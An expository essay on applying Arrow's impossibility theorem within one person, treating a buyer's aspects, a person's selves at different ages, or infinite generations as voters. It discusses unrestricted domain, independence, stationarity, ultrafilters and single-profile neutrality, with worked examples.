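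Unrestricted domain requires Ben's method to give an answer whatever the three rows are. This makes some sense because a test drive or a new price list can quickly change a row. Another reason, from Binder, is that the same procedure should work for different people, whose rankings differ. Susan Hurley starts from this condition when she objects to applying the theorem within one person, because some tables may be impossible when the rows are criteria.

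Weak Pareto requires Ben to prefer A to C, because A is better on all three aspects in his table. This is hard to dispute if the table includes every aspect he cares about. But if he also cares about how a car looks, and the table leaves that out, he could sensibly prefer C. An election avoids this difficulty because the electoral roll determines whose rankings count.

Under independence, his preference between B and C depends only on how those two compare for fuel economy, room and price. A's position in each row must make no difference.

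An aspect is a dictator if Ben always prefers the car that is strictly better on it, in every possible table. It would be odd if the colour of the dashboard always decided, but much less odd if safety did. Binder refers to work by David Kelsey, also from 1986, on how counter-intuitive even a weaker kind of rule by one objective becomes when the objectives are very narrow. So whether Ben has a dictator depends partly on how we divide up what he cares about. For example, if he always prefers the car that is cheapest to own, he has a dictator if we treat fuel economy and price as one aspect, "cost", but may have none if we treat them as two.

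Economists already assume that Ben meets the remaining condition, overall ordering. According to *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, their standard practice at least since Arrow has been to assume that a single ordering sums up all of a person's tastes and values. But the theorem implies that if Ben's method can handle any table, respects agreement among all the aspects, compares two cars without regard to the third, and has no dictator, then for at least one table he does not have the ordering that economists attribute to him.

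Vienneau's own illustration is less successful. In it, three aspects rank the cars in Ana's pattern, and the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. He argues that these choices satisfy the no-dictator condition, the Pareto principle and, "trivially", independence, but he can't test independence with only one table because it compares two. As in Ana's case, someone with only this table could adopt any ordering of the three cars without breaking weak Pareto.

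### Character

According to Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010), Krause in later work uses the term "character" for a person's method of choosing when aspects conflict. Character is close to an aggregation rule but can be broader, since a person's method of choosing may not yield an ordering.

The word separates what people care about from how they settle conflicts among those things. Vienneau (2015), in *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, suggests that two people could have the same inner rankings and still choose differently because they combine them by different procedures. Suppose Ben applies the points rule to his table. A gets eight points, B six and C four, so he ranks the cars A, B, C. Cara has the same three rows but goes by fuel economy and looks at the other aspects only to break ties, so she ranks the cars A, C, B.

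Ben and Cara both buy A, so a salesman watching them would see no difference. If the dealer has no A left, Ben buys B and Cara buys C, even though they agree about every fact and care about the same three things.

The theorem limits the characters that a person can have. Cara's character meets every condition except the ban on dictators. She always has an ordering, but the smallest difference in fuel economy outweighs any difference in room and price. Ben's character breaks independence. A third buyer, Dora, compares the cars two at a time and goes by the majority of aspects, as May thought his 17 students did. On this table she agrees with Ben, but on others her preferences form a cycle. Someone who always buys the make his father drove, however it compares with the rest, has an ordering and no dictator among his aspects, but he violates weak Pareto. Someone who counts aspects as Dora does,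 but cannot decide when the count produces a cycle, has a method that does not cover every table.

Of these characters, Ben's is probably the easiest to accept in one person. McLean defends independence by arguing that voters could otherwise gain by misreporting their rankings. That argument does not apply to Ben, whose rankings come from aspects such as fuel economy, not from voters with an interest in misleading him. He can still get his facts wrong or deceive himself about them. But his method has a different fault, which is that it treats every step in a ranking as equally large, though A may use half as much fuel as C while C uses only slightly less than B.

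Even a settled rule may not determine a person's choices, because the result can depend on how the person groups the considerations. Nurmi applies Ostrogorski's paradox, from voting theory, to one person comparing two candidates, X and Y. The person judges them by five criteria on each of three issues.

| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
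| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |

If the person first asks which candidate is better on each criterion, X wins by three criteria to two. If the person first asks which candidate is better on each issue, Y wins all three issues, each by three criteria to two. Both procedures use majority voting, and Arrow's theorem does not apply because there are only two options.

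Nurmi concludes that the person has no preference between X and Y, and that preferences can plausibly be incomplete in such cases. That seems too strong. The table shows that "go by the majority" describes two different characters. Somebody who has one of them does have a preference, so only a person who feels equally bound by both has none.

Vienneau also wonders whether people use different procedures in different contexts, which would let an outsider change someone's choice by changing the context. He does not see how an experiment could discover both a person's inner rankings and the procedure for combining them. May's design partly solves this problem, because he told his students how the partners compared on each criterion and so did not have to discover their inner rankings. An experimenter could describe three partners, record a student's choice between x and y, and then change only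 z's place in the rankings. A student whose choice between x and y then changed would violate independence, as Ben does but Cara and Dora do not.

### One ordering per person

In *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, Brennan (2008) gives the name "single utility assumption" to the idea that a person can rank all the available actions, and he finds it very attractive. Arrow's theorem does not refute this assumption, since Ben and Cara each have an ordering whatever their rows look like. An economist can consistently hold that everyone is like either Ben or Cara.

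Most economic theory takes a person's ordering as given and stable over time. But an ordering that comes from several others needs explaining, because it depends on the person's character as well as on those orderings, and a change in either can change what the person buys. Suppose the dealer has sold the last A, and Ben now buys C instead of B. He may have learned that C has become the cheapest of the three, or he may have started to decide as Cara does. Either way his ordering is now A, C, B, so an economist who starts from that ordering cannot tell which happened. But if B then became the cheapest, Ben would go back to it in the first case and not in the second.

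Vienneau concludes, more harshly, that an orthodox economist must either call the person with cyclic choices irrational or admit to "learning and teaching error". The economist could also reply that such people are rare. May's experiment is evidence against that reply when criteria conflict evenly, as he designed them to, but it does not show how often people meet such conflicts when they shop.

Rizvi (2001), in *Preference Formation and the Axioms of Choice*, argues that forming preferences will not in general produce preferences that satisfy the usual axioms, such as transitivity. He applies Sen's result about private spheres within one person, which would mean that different considerations settle different choices. Few people would choose a car by letting fuel economy decide between A and B and space decide between B and C. It is easier to imagine someone who lets conscience settle some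 choices and comfort others. Rizvi's result depends on several conditions, so it too allows for people whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

### Aspects at one time and rankings that change

Faust's two souls live in his breast at the same time. May's students had all three criteria before them when they chose, and so does Ben. The argument so far therefore concerns aspects of a person at one time, and none of the conditions, as translated for Ben, involves time. Other writers extended the theorem to a person at different times, such as Ana at 25, 45 and 65. Binder, who also studies rankings that a person holds at the same time, refers readers interested in multiple selves over time to a 2008 working paper by Conrad Heilmann.

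Binder's own analysis deals with time only through a condition called monotonicity, which requires some continuity in a person's overall preference when their identities change. Suppose Ana already prefers the house to travel and then becomes a parent, and as a parent she also ranks the house above travel. Under monotonicity, she must still prefer the house overall. The condition does not determine her overall preference if she ranks travel above the house as a parent, or if she gives up an identity under which she ranked the house higher.

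Krause returned to Faust in "Collective Dynamics of Faustian Agents", his essay in a 2010 book honouring Steedman. Vienneau had earlier written out by hand what his imaginary car buyer would choose from every possible selection of cars. Three cars give only seven selections, but ten give 1,023. Krause's notion of character appealed to Vienneau because it supplies a general method and allows for many different ones. As Vienneau understands the essay, Krause also lets a person's rankings change with experience, which leads to a formal model of opinion dynamics, or how people's opinions develop over time.

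In Ana's table, each row is her ordering at one age, and all three rows count together. If experience changes a person's rankings by aspect, the person instead has a whole table at each moment, and each new table replaces the old one.

Suppose all three car buyers choose A and, after driving it for a year, have learned that it uses more fuel and has less room than C.

| Aspect | First | Second | Third |
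|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | C | A | B |
| Room | B | C | A |
| Price | A | B | C |

Cara now prefers C, since she goes by fuel economy. Ben gives each car six points, so he is indifferent between all three. A year ago he preferred B to C, and he lost that preference without learning anything about how B compares with C. Dora had an ordering a year ago but now has cyclic preferences, because by majority A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. She decides the same way as before, so whether she has an ordering depends on the cars as well as on her character.

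Nurmi applies Nick Baigent's 1987 theorem to a single chooser. If a person's method treats all criteria equally and respects agreement among all of them, then in some situations a mistake about a few criteria changes the choice more than a mistake about many would. Ben's method meets both conditions, so he cannot count on small corrections to his rankings having small effects on what he buys.

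## Earlier and later selves as voters

When Ben chose a car, the voters were his aspects, and a change of mind replaced his whole table. In Ana's original table, the voters are her selves at 25, 45 and 65, so the table already includes her changes of mind.

### A change of mind and a different life

Ana ranks travel first at 25 and last at 45. If each self is a voter, this is a disagreement between two voters within one profile, like that between two citizens on election day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second profile as the preferences of the same people in another possible world, where their tastes and values are different. For Ana, these would be the rankings her selves would have had in a different life, such as one in which she spent her childhood moving between rented flats and therefore thought more highly of houses at 25 and at 65.

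| Ana's age | The life she leads | A life she might have led |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | T, H, P | H, T, P |
| 45 | H, P, T | H, P, T |
| 65 | P, T, H | P, H, T |

Each column shows how Ana's preferences change during one life, and each row shows how her preferences at one age depend on the life she has led.

In both lives Ana prefers the house to the pension at 25 and 45, and the pension to the house at 65, so independence requires her overall preference between those two to be the same in both. The same holds for travel and the pension. Only her preferences between travel and the house differ between the two lives. In the second she prefers the house at every age, so by weak Pareto she must prefer it overall. Independence does not limit how much her preferences can change between 25 and 45, so people's freedom to change their minds is no objection to it.

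Arrow considered many profiles, which for Ana include lives she will never lead, because we may need a rule before we know the voters' preferences. That fits Ana at 25, who knows the first row of her table and can only guess the others. By 65 she knows all three rows, so this reason mostly no longer applies. The encyclopedia gives two other reasons that do not depend on this kind of ignorance. Serge Kolm suggested in 1996 that preferences people might have had are relevant when we justify a procedure. Considering other profiles also shows how much an error in the data would matter, and Ana at 65 may well misremember what she wanted at 25.

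One of Ana's three selves is a dictator only if its preferences would prevail in every life she might have led, including those in which the other two selves both disagree with it. Her life could therefore go in every respect as she wanted at 45 without the 45-year-old being a dictator. Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that one voter may happen to win on every issue in a single profile, even under a perfectly democratic procedure.

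### The self who acts

Only one of Ana's selves exists when the inheritance arrives, and that self makes the choice. If Ana does what she prefers at that time, she travels if the money comes at 25, buys a house if it comes at 45, and takes the pension if it comes at 65.

Arrow's dictator is one fixed voter, whereas "the present self" refers to a different voter at each age. Ana's policy of doing what she now prefers copies the first row of the table at 25, the second at 45 and the third at 65. These are three aggregation rules, each with its own dictator, and no single self is decisive throughout her life.

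Economists have sometimes judged welfare by one fixed self instead. Rasmusen (2012) describes Gruber and Koszegi's 2001 model of smoking, in which altruism and the effects of addiction link a person's successive selves. Gruber and Koszegi measure welfare by the first self's utility, so later selves count only as far as the first one cares about them. Rasmusen argues that one can defend discouraging vice for the sake of future selves without this measure.

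When the self at each time makes that time's decision, the deciding selves can end up with an outcome that they all rank below another they could have had. This cannot happen with a fixed dictator. Suppose that Ana, at 25, can either buy a house or keep the money until she is 45, when she will no longer be able to afford a house and will have to choose between travel and a pension. At 25 she most wants to travel, so she keeps the money for a long journey. At 45 she prefers the pension and buys it. Yet at both ages she ranks the house above the pension. Ana could have avoided this at 25 by foreseeing her change of mind and buying the house.

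Pettigrew thinks that even with foresight, no single self should always decide. His example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But she expects the training to make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew holds that she should weigh how well each job fits the values she would have in it, and also take into account which of those values she has now, which she can't do if her present or later self is a dictator.

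This assumes that the present self must take the other selves' preferences into account. On one view of persons, a person's temporal stages are the fundamental agents, so the requirements of rationality apply to the stages. *Prudence and Perdurance* discusses why one stage should care about another in the way that people care about their own future. Opponents of the view argue that a stage would have no reason to do so. If they are right about that, and Ana at 45 is only a stage, she has no reason to adopt a rule that gives her other selves a vote, and so no reason to accept the ban on dictators.

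Pettigrew suggests that the present self might also influence the result by changing its own ranking. This differs from McLean's worry about misreported rankings, which Pettigrew says does not arise here because a person combines the true rankings of her selves. In his example, a person ranks five careers, with police officer first and librarian second. She thinks two later selves are equally likely, and both would put librarian first. With five points for a first place and one for a last, averaged over her present self and the possible later ones, librarian scores 4.5 and police officer 4.25. If she can make herself dislike libraries so much that she ranks librarian last, its score falls to 3 and police officer wins. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this and does not consider it a strong objection to the points rule. It is also hard to call this cheating, because someone who has really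 come to dislike libraries is reporting her true ranking.

Past selves are in a weaker position than future ones. A government that builds a road can compensate the people whose houses it demolishes. Ana at 45 can similarly compensate herself at 65 by saving, but nothing she does at 65 can affect the 25-year-old who wanted to travel, and she can't ask the 25-year-old anything. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who wanted to play in a band for years but recently lost all interest in that and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If each year of her adult life had one vote, the band might win, but few people would consider that a good reason to join it.

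Arrow's conditions allow Blandine to ignore her former selves and count only her present and future ones. The ban on dictators rules out a voter who always prevails, but it permits rules that give some voters no influence. If she ignored her former selves, she would have fewer voters every year, and the one voter left on the last day of her life would be a dictator.

Future selves can lose out as well, because an earlier self can bind them. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He now wants to sign, but he knows that after retiring he will prefer to give the money to his children.

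### Voters who depend on the choice

Fernando expects his values to change whether or not he signs. Aneri's later values depend on which job she takes.

| Job Aneri takes | What she prefers now | What she will prefer later |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | Conservation | Conservation |
| Police officer | Conservation | Police |

The two rows are two different lists of voters. On the first, conservation wins unanimously. On the second, the vote is tied.

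Arrow's problem arises only once the voters and the options are fixed. Real electorates change from one election to the next, but according to the encyclopedia the theorem still matters for them, because if no good rule exists for even one fixed electorate, there is presumably none for a series of different ones. This argument does not quite cover Aneri, because her electorate differs between the options within a single choice, so no single profile determines how the two jobs compare.

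Aneri could put every possible later self on one list. This would fix the list and the theorem would apply, but she would be giving votes to selves who will never exist. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, rejects such votes, arguing that prudence should ignore the attitude a person would have had to a life if she had not led it. If so, Aneri should ignore what she would think of police work as a conservation officer, and of conservation as a police officer. That leaves how each later self feels about her own job. Rankings cannot express this, because Aneri would need to know how strongly each later self likes the life she has. Pettigrew keeps the separate lists and averages over them according to how likely each one is, and in his full theory he gives the selves different weights.

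### When every self agrees

Weak Pareto seems hard to dispute when the voters are selves. If Ana prefers the house to travel at every age, it is hard to see which self she could be choosing travel for. But this rarely settles large decisions. Bricker (1980) observes in *Prudence* that a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea at another, and in Ana's original table the three ages do not all agree on any pair.

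Agreement among later selves also counts for less when the choice helps to produce it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and find that hers falls short. If she stays single, her standards will remain lower and she will wish she had married. Whichever she does, all her later selves will prefer the other life. In another case in the paper, a person will prefer whichever life she chooses. Her later selves will all agree with her choice, but they would have agreed just as firmly with the opposite one, so their agreement gives her no reason to choose either life.

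In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love the child so much that she prefers having had that child to having had any other. All her selves after the birth would then approve of her decision not to wait, but it would be perverse to conceive now for that reason.

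Agreement can mislead even when the list of voters is fixed. Pettigrew imagines Isaak and Jeremy, who both prefer Silvio's to a Thai restaurant.

| | Chance of chicken curry | Value if the Thai restaurant serves chicken | Value if it serves vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 10% | Thai 10, Silvio's 3 | Thai 1, Silvio's 2 |
| Jeremy | 90% | Thai 3, Silvio's 4 | Thai 2, Silvio's 1 |

Given his own beliefs, Isaak's expected value is 2.1 for Silvio's and 1.9 for the Thai restaurant. Jeremy's are 3.7 and 2.9. But if they average their beliefs and their values separately before calculating expected values, the two menus become equally likely, and the Thai restaurant scores 4 against 2.5 for Silvio's. Both men prefer Silvio's only because they differ in their beliefs about the menu and in how they value the food. Pettigrew concludes that such agreement is superficial and that a good rule need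 not preserve it.

Ana's selves could agree in the same way. Suppose that at 25 she wants to travel but expects a war to close the borders, so she prefers the house. At 65 she knows that the war never came, but she no longer wants to travel, so she prefers the house too. Without her mistaken belief about the war, she would have preferred travel at 25. Weak Pareto is therefore much more convincing when the selves have the same information. At 65, Ana can at least correct the beliefs behind her earlier preference while leaving the values behind it unchanged.

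### Voters without end

Ana's table has only three selves. Economists who added time to Arrow's theorem usually considered an infinite series of voters, one for each period, representing the generations of a society.

Arrow's theorem fails for such a series because the last step in its proof, which keeps splitting a decisive group until one voter is left, need never end. If the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, the decisive group might first be the even numbers, then the multiples of four, then the multiples of eight, and each of these groups is infinite. Peter Fishburn published this observation in 1970. *Multi-Profile Intertemporal Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2012) reports that Julian Blau had known since 1960 that infinitely many voters allow rules without a dictator, but did not publish it.

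The rest of the proof still holds. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann in 1972, and Bengt Hansson in 1976, showed that under Arrow's other conditions the decisive groups form what mathematicians call an *ultrafilter*. This means that three things are true of them:

- The empty group is not decisive.
- If the voters divide into two groups, one of the two is decisive.
- If two groups are decisive, the voters who belong to both are a decisive group.

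The second property comes from splitting the group of all voters. To prove the third, let A and B be decisive groups, and take a profile in which voters who belong to both groups rank z first, x second and y third. Those who belong only to A put x above the other two, and those who belong only to B put x below the other two. Everyone in A prefers x to y, and everyone in B prefers z to x, so the overall ranking puts z above x and x above y, and by transitivity z above y. Only the voters who belong to both groups had to prefer z to y, so they are decisive for that pair and, by the expansion step, for every pair.

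With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter has one voter who belongs to every decisive group, and that voter is Arrow's dictator. With infinitely many voters, there are also "free" ultrafilters, in which no single voter is decisive. By the second property, the group of all voters except voter 1 is then decisive, and so is the group of all voters except voter 2. By the third property, the group that excludes both is decisive too, and the same reasoning applies to excluding any finite number of voters. So if all the voters after the first million agree, they prevail over the first million.

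Nobody can use such a rule in practice. Bossert and Suzumura explain that mathematicians cannot define a free ultrafilter explicitly and can prove that one exists only by using indirect methods related to the axiom of choice. The resulting overall preferences are also discontinuous by most standard measures, so a tiny change in the options can reverse a ranking.

### The first generation as dictator

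The voters in Hansson's result have no particular order, but Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, order them by time. Each option is an infinite stream of outcomes, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), in which generation 1 experiences x₁, generation 2 experiences x₂, and so on. Every generation ranks whole streams.

The new condition, *stationarity*, adapts an idea that Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1960. Suppose two streams begin with the same outcome. If we remove that outcome from both and move everything else one period earlier, the overall preference between the streams must not change. In symbols, if x₁ = y₁, then (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) R (y₁, y₂, y₃, …) exactly when (x₂, x₃, …) R (y₂, y₃, …). The usual way of discounting the future satisfies this condition.

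Ferejohn and Page proved that generation 1 is a dictator under any rule that satisfies stationarity, unrestricted domain, overall ordering, weak Pareto and independence. The proof in Bossert and Suzumura's survey uses only four streams. Suppose each generation cares only about where it lives in its own period, and all prefer the city to the village.

| Stream | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
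| p | city | city | village | city | village | city | … |
| q | city | village | city | village | city | village | … |
| r | village | city | village | city | village | city | … |
| s | village | village | city | village | city | village | … |

Removing the first outcome turns p into q, q into r, r into q, and s into r. Streams p and q both begin in the city, so by stationarity p ranks against q the same way q ranks against r. Streams r and s both begin in the village, so r also ranks against s the same way q ranks against r. Therefore, if q is above r, the order from best to worst is p, q, r, s. If r is above q, the order is s, r, q, p.

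Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered generations are decisive. The even generations prefer r to q. If they were decisive, r would be above q and s above p. But they all prefer p to s, so the odd generations must be decisive, which puts q above r and p above s.

Generations 3, 5, 7 and so on prefer s to p but have lost, so they are not decisive. By the second property of ultrafilters, the remaining generations, meaning generation 1 and the even generations, are decisive. This group and the odd generations have only generation 1 in common, so by the third property generation 1 is decisive by itself.

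Ferejohn and Page concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". The first generation is the only possible dictator because stationarity removes periods only from the front of a stream.

They left open whether any rule meets all their conditions. Edward Packel showed in 1980 that none does. His proof assumes only unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, stationarity and a complete overall preference, without independence or transitivity. The first three streams are enough to show why. Suppose odd generations now prefer the village and even ones the city, and that generation 1 compares two streams by their third period when its own period is the same in both. Everyone then prefers p to q, so p is above q by weak Pareto, and q is above r by stationarity. But everyone also prefers r to q, so weak Pareto puts r above q. Copying generation 1's ordering does not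 help, because that ordering itself violates stationarity.

Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, strengthened this result by showing that it holds even if the overall preference is incomplete. It also holds if each generation cares only about its own period and later ones.

Packel avoided the problem by allowing only profiles in which each generation's own ordering is stationary. Copying generation 1's ordering then meets the conditions, including independence, but generation 1 is still the dictator under every rule that meets them.

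Bossert and Suzumura objected to stationarity itself, finding it counter-intuitive to remove the first generation's outcome but still count that generation's preferences about what remains. They proposed removing the first generation's ordering as well, a condition they call *multi-profile stationarity*. They also assumed that each generation cares only about its own period. Under that assumption, some rules satisfy weak Pareto and the original stationarity, such as one that evaluates every period by the first generation's tastes. But no such rule can also satisfy independence, as Bossert and Suzumura showed in the survey, and none can treat two streams as tied whenever every generation is indifferent between them.

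If multi-profile stationarity replaces the original condition, exactly one rule satisfies all of these requirements. Bossert and Suzumura call it the *chronological dictatorship*. Generation 1 decides between any two streams unless it is indifferent, in which case generation 2 decides. If generation 2 is also indifferent, generation 3 decides, and so on.

### From generations to selves

These theorems apply to one person only if we assume that she has an infinite sequence of selves. A mortal whose selves each last a year has only finitely many. Arrow's original theorem applies to her directly and implies that one of her selves is a dictator, but it does not determine which one. Stationarity cannot be applied to a finite life without modification, because removing the first year from an eighty-year life leaves a seventy-nine-year life, which was not among the options.

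The same outcomes must also be available in every period. In an earlier version of their paper, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) call this assumption rather restrictive even for generations, since technology changes what people can consume. It is more restrictive for one person, who can become a parent at 30 but not at 5. Bossert and Suzumura accept it because the original stationarity condition requires some generations to judge outcomes that belong to other periods. Multi-profile stationarity does not require this, so it allows the outcomes to differ from period to period.

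The list of selves must not depend on which stream the person chooses. If a year in the village would change what she wants in later years, as police training would change what Aneri wants, the two streams have different voters.

The assumption that each voter cares only about its own period is least plausible when the voters are one person's selves at different times. Ana at 25 would have to be indifferent between comfort and misery at 65, so long as her life at 25 was the same, and so would have no reason to save. If Ana's selves can also care about later periods, Packel's impossibility result holds again under the original stationarity condition.

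Callender (2023) admits in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* that stationarity has little intuitive appeal as a norm, and tries to derive it from premises that have more. The multi-profile version raises a further difficulty when applied to one person, because it removes each period's self from the list of voters once that period is over. This does no harm if the self cared only about that period. But Blandine's former selves cared a great deal about what she would do later, so in her case the condition amounts to denying them any say.

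For a person who met all these assumptions, the chronological dictatorship and the policy of doing what she now prefers would lead to the same choices. Her first self would decide the first period, her second self would decide the second from the streams still available, and no later self would want to depart from the plan. The selves who decide in turn would then follow a single rule in Arrow's sense, with the first self as dictator. Under that rule, a slightly better first year outweighs any loss in later years.

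## Which combinations of rankings can occur within one person

Unrestricted domain requires Ana's rule to cover all 2,197 tables, though she will live through only one of them. Arrow's reason for the condition was that we may have to choose a rule before we know the voters' tastes. By the same reasoning, a rule can cover fewer cases when we know more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow accepted this. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule needs no answer for a person who wants a smaller one. How many tables Ana's rule must cover therefore depends on how much she can know in advance about which rankings occur together.

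### Criteria that cannot change their minds

Susan Hurley argued in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985), and again in a 1989 book, that when the voters are moral criteria, we know a great deal about their rankings in advance. Suppose Ana's sister asks how much money she inherited, and Ana can tell the truth, change the subject or lie. Honesty ranks these options in that order. A citizen could have ranked three candidates differently, but honesty could not have ranked the lie above the truth, because a lie that was more honest than the truth would not be a lie. A rule for weighing honesty against kindness therefore never has to handle a combination of rankings in which honesty puts the lie first. Hurley concluded that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition for such a rule.

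Her argument relies on *supervenience*, the principle that two options cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some ordinary fact, such as what Ana tells her sister or who gets hurt. In Arrow's framework, the options stay fixed while the rankings vary. But fixing all the facts about the options also fixes how each moral criterion ranks them, so only one table of rankings is possible.

Other criteria leave more open. Michael Morreau later called criteria like Hurley's "rigid", in a debate about how scientists choose between theories. In his view simplicity is rigid, because a theory that is simpler than its rival could not have been the less simple of the two. Fit with the data is not rigid, because the data might have been different. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely accepts this distinction, and it applies to Ben's cars too. A car's room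 comes with its design, but a dealer can change its price overnight. (*Beyond Arrow* (2026) likewise rejects unrestricted domain for benchmarks, where the "voters" are performance metrics.)

Okasha replies that excluding some combinations of rankings may not be enough, because many smaller sets of combinations lead to the same impossibility. A typical proof needs only three options that the voters can rank in every combination, however predictable their other rankings are. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one rigid and one not. If neither criterion ever ties two options, some rule meets all the other conditions.

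Suppose Ben compares three cars only by room and price. By room, they always rank B, A, C, but by price they can rank in any order. He could always put B first and let price decide between A and C. This rule gives him an ordering every time, and he compares each pair without regard to the third car. The rule never overrides an agreement between the two aspects, since no car has more room than B. Neither aspect is a dictator, because price overrides room when C is cheaper than A, and room overrides price when B is not the cheapest.

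The rule is still poor, since Ben prefers B to A even if B costs ten times as much. Weymark showed that some such fault is unavoidable here, because among any three options there is at least one pair that a single criterion always decides. Hurley's objection therefore blocks the theorem as Arrow stated it, but the rules this allows may be little better than a dictatorship.

### Selves that might have ranked differently

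A self resembles a citizen more than a criterion because its ranking could have been different. Okasha's example of an ordinary voter is Bob, an elderly man who prefers Labour to the Liberal Democrats and both to the Conservatives. Bob might have moved to the right in middle age and reversed his ranking, or tired of politics and become indifferent. Similarly, Ana at 65 could have ranked travel, the house and the pension in any of the thirteen possible ways. Supervenience allows this, because if her preferences had been different, other facts about her, such as what had happened to her, would have been different too.

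As Ana gets older and learns more of her rankings, the number of tables that are still possible falls.

| Age at which Ana chooses a rule | Rows she already knows | Tables still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | the first | 169 |
| 45 | the first two | 13 |
| 65 | all three | 1 |

If ignorance were the only reason to cover many tables, her rule could cover fewer of them at each age, and Arrow's other conditions would become easier to meet. At 25, her rule could always put travel first and let the majority of her three ages decide between the house and the pension. This rule meets the other four conditions on all 169 tables. Her three ages can't unanimously prefer another option to travel when the 25-year-old puts travel first, and the 25-year-old is not a dictator because the other two ages can outvote her on the house and the pension.

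At 45 she could also adopt the ranking H, T, P regardless of what she will want at 65. The rankings in her first two rows agree only in placing the house above the pension, so weak Pareto requires nothing else. The ranking she adopts reverses her preference at 25 between travel and the house, and her preference at 45 between travel and the pension. It also conflicts with her preferences at 65 in many of the 13 tables. So there is no dictator, even though her preferences at 65 have no influence on the result.

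A rule can meet the conditions on such a small domain and still be a bad rule. Kolm points out that other tables of rankings matter when we justify a procedure. This counts against Ana's rule at 45, because the result would be the same whatever she came to want at 65.

### One table with many options

The economist Paul Samuelson thought that the other tables were beside the point. A judgement about a society's welfare, he wrote in 1967, needs "one and only one" of the 2,197 possible patterns. If he is right, independence does nothing, because there is no second table to compare with the first. In 1976 two papers answered him with impossibility theorems about a single table: Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng. They replaced independence with a condition now called *single-profile neutrality*:

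If every voter ranks x against y the same way as z against w, then the overall preference must also rank x against y the same way as z against w.

Under neutrality, if xRᵢy exactly when zRᵢw, and yRᵢx exactly when wRᵢz, for every voter i, then xRy exactly when zRw, and yRx exactly when wRz. This condition applies to two pairs of options within one table, whereas independence applies to the same pair in two tables.

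Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, prove a version of the theorem for two people whose rankings match Ana's at 25 and 65. At 25 she ranks travel first, then the house, then the pension. At 65 she ranks the pension first, then travel, then the house. Both selves prefer travel to the house, so travel must rank above the house overall. The pension is below both other options at 25 and above both at 65, so by neutrality the overall ranking must place it in the same relation to travel as to the house.

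- If the pension ranks below both, the result is T, H, P, which is the ordering at 25.
- If it ranks above both, the result is P, T, H, which is the ordering at 65.
- If it ties with both, travel and the house must tie with each other, although both selves prefer travel.

The third case is impossible, so one of the two selves is a dictator, at least in the weak sense that her preferences prevail throughout this one table.

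With all three ages, neutrality doesn't constrain Ana's original table, because no two comparisons divide the ages in the same way. She could treat the three options as tied, so no self would be a dictator. For more than two voters, Feldman and Serrano use a stronger condition. If x beats y with the support of certain voters, then any option with at least those supporters and no new opponents must also win.

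Under this condition, Ana can still treat her three options as tied, but adding a fourth can make that impossible. Suppose she could also use the money to open a shop (S), which she never ranks higher than third.

| Ana's age | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | T | H | P | S |
| 45 | H | P | S | T |
| 65 | P | T | H | S |

At every age she prefers the house to the shop, so the house ranks above the shop overall. At 25 and 65 she prefers travel to both, and at 45 she prefers both to travel. Travel and the house cannot tie overall, because travel would then have to tie with the shop as well, which would make the house and the shop tie.

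If the house ranks above travel, the 45-year-old has prevailed alone and, by the stronger condition, prevails on every pair. If travel ranks above the house, we compare travel with the pension. If travel ranks higher, the 25-year-old has prevailed alone. Otherwise the pension ranks at least as high as travel and therefore above the house, an ordering only the 65-year-old wants. In each case one self dictates, and this result depends on including an option that Ana would never choose.

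Parks's condition requires much more variety than this, with at least 27 options when there are three voters, as Feldman and Serrano report. Someone choosing a town to live in may have that many options, but their rankings of the towns would still have to agree and disagree in the right patterns.

### Why neutrality is hard to accept

Samuelson called neutrality "gratuitous" and attacked it with an example. Two hungry people are to share a hundred chocolates, and each wants as many as possible. Suppose we think it better to take one chocolate from a person who has all hundred and give it to the other, who has none. The two people disagree about every further transfer in the same way, with the giver against it and the receiver for it. Neutrality therefore implies that every further transfer is also an improvement, until the receiver has all the chocolates and the giver has none.

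The same problem arises with Ana's savings. Suppose that her selves at 25 and 65 each want as much of a fixed sum as possible. If saving the first thousand pounds for her old age is better, neutrality implies that saving the last thousand is better too, even if she would starve at 25.

Feldman and Serrano answer that one could instead call the first transfer neither better nor worse. All divisions would then tie, which is consistent, but a person who is indifferent between an even division and leaving nothing for one of her selves is hardly prudent. They also point out that majority voting, like any method that only counts who prefers what, satisfies neutrality. That seems to me a reason against using such a method to decide Ana's savings.

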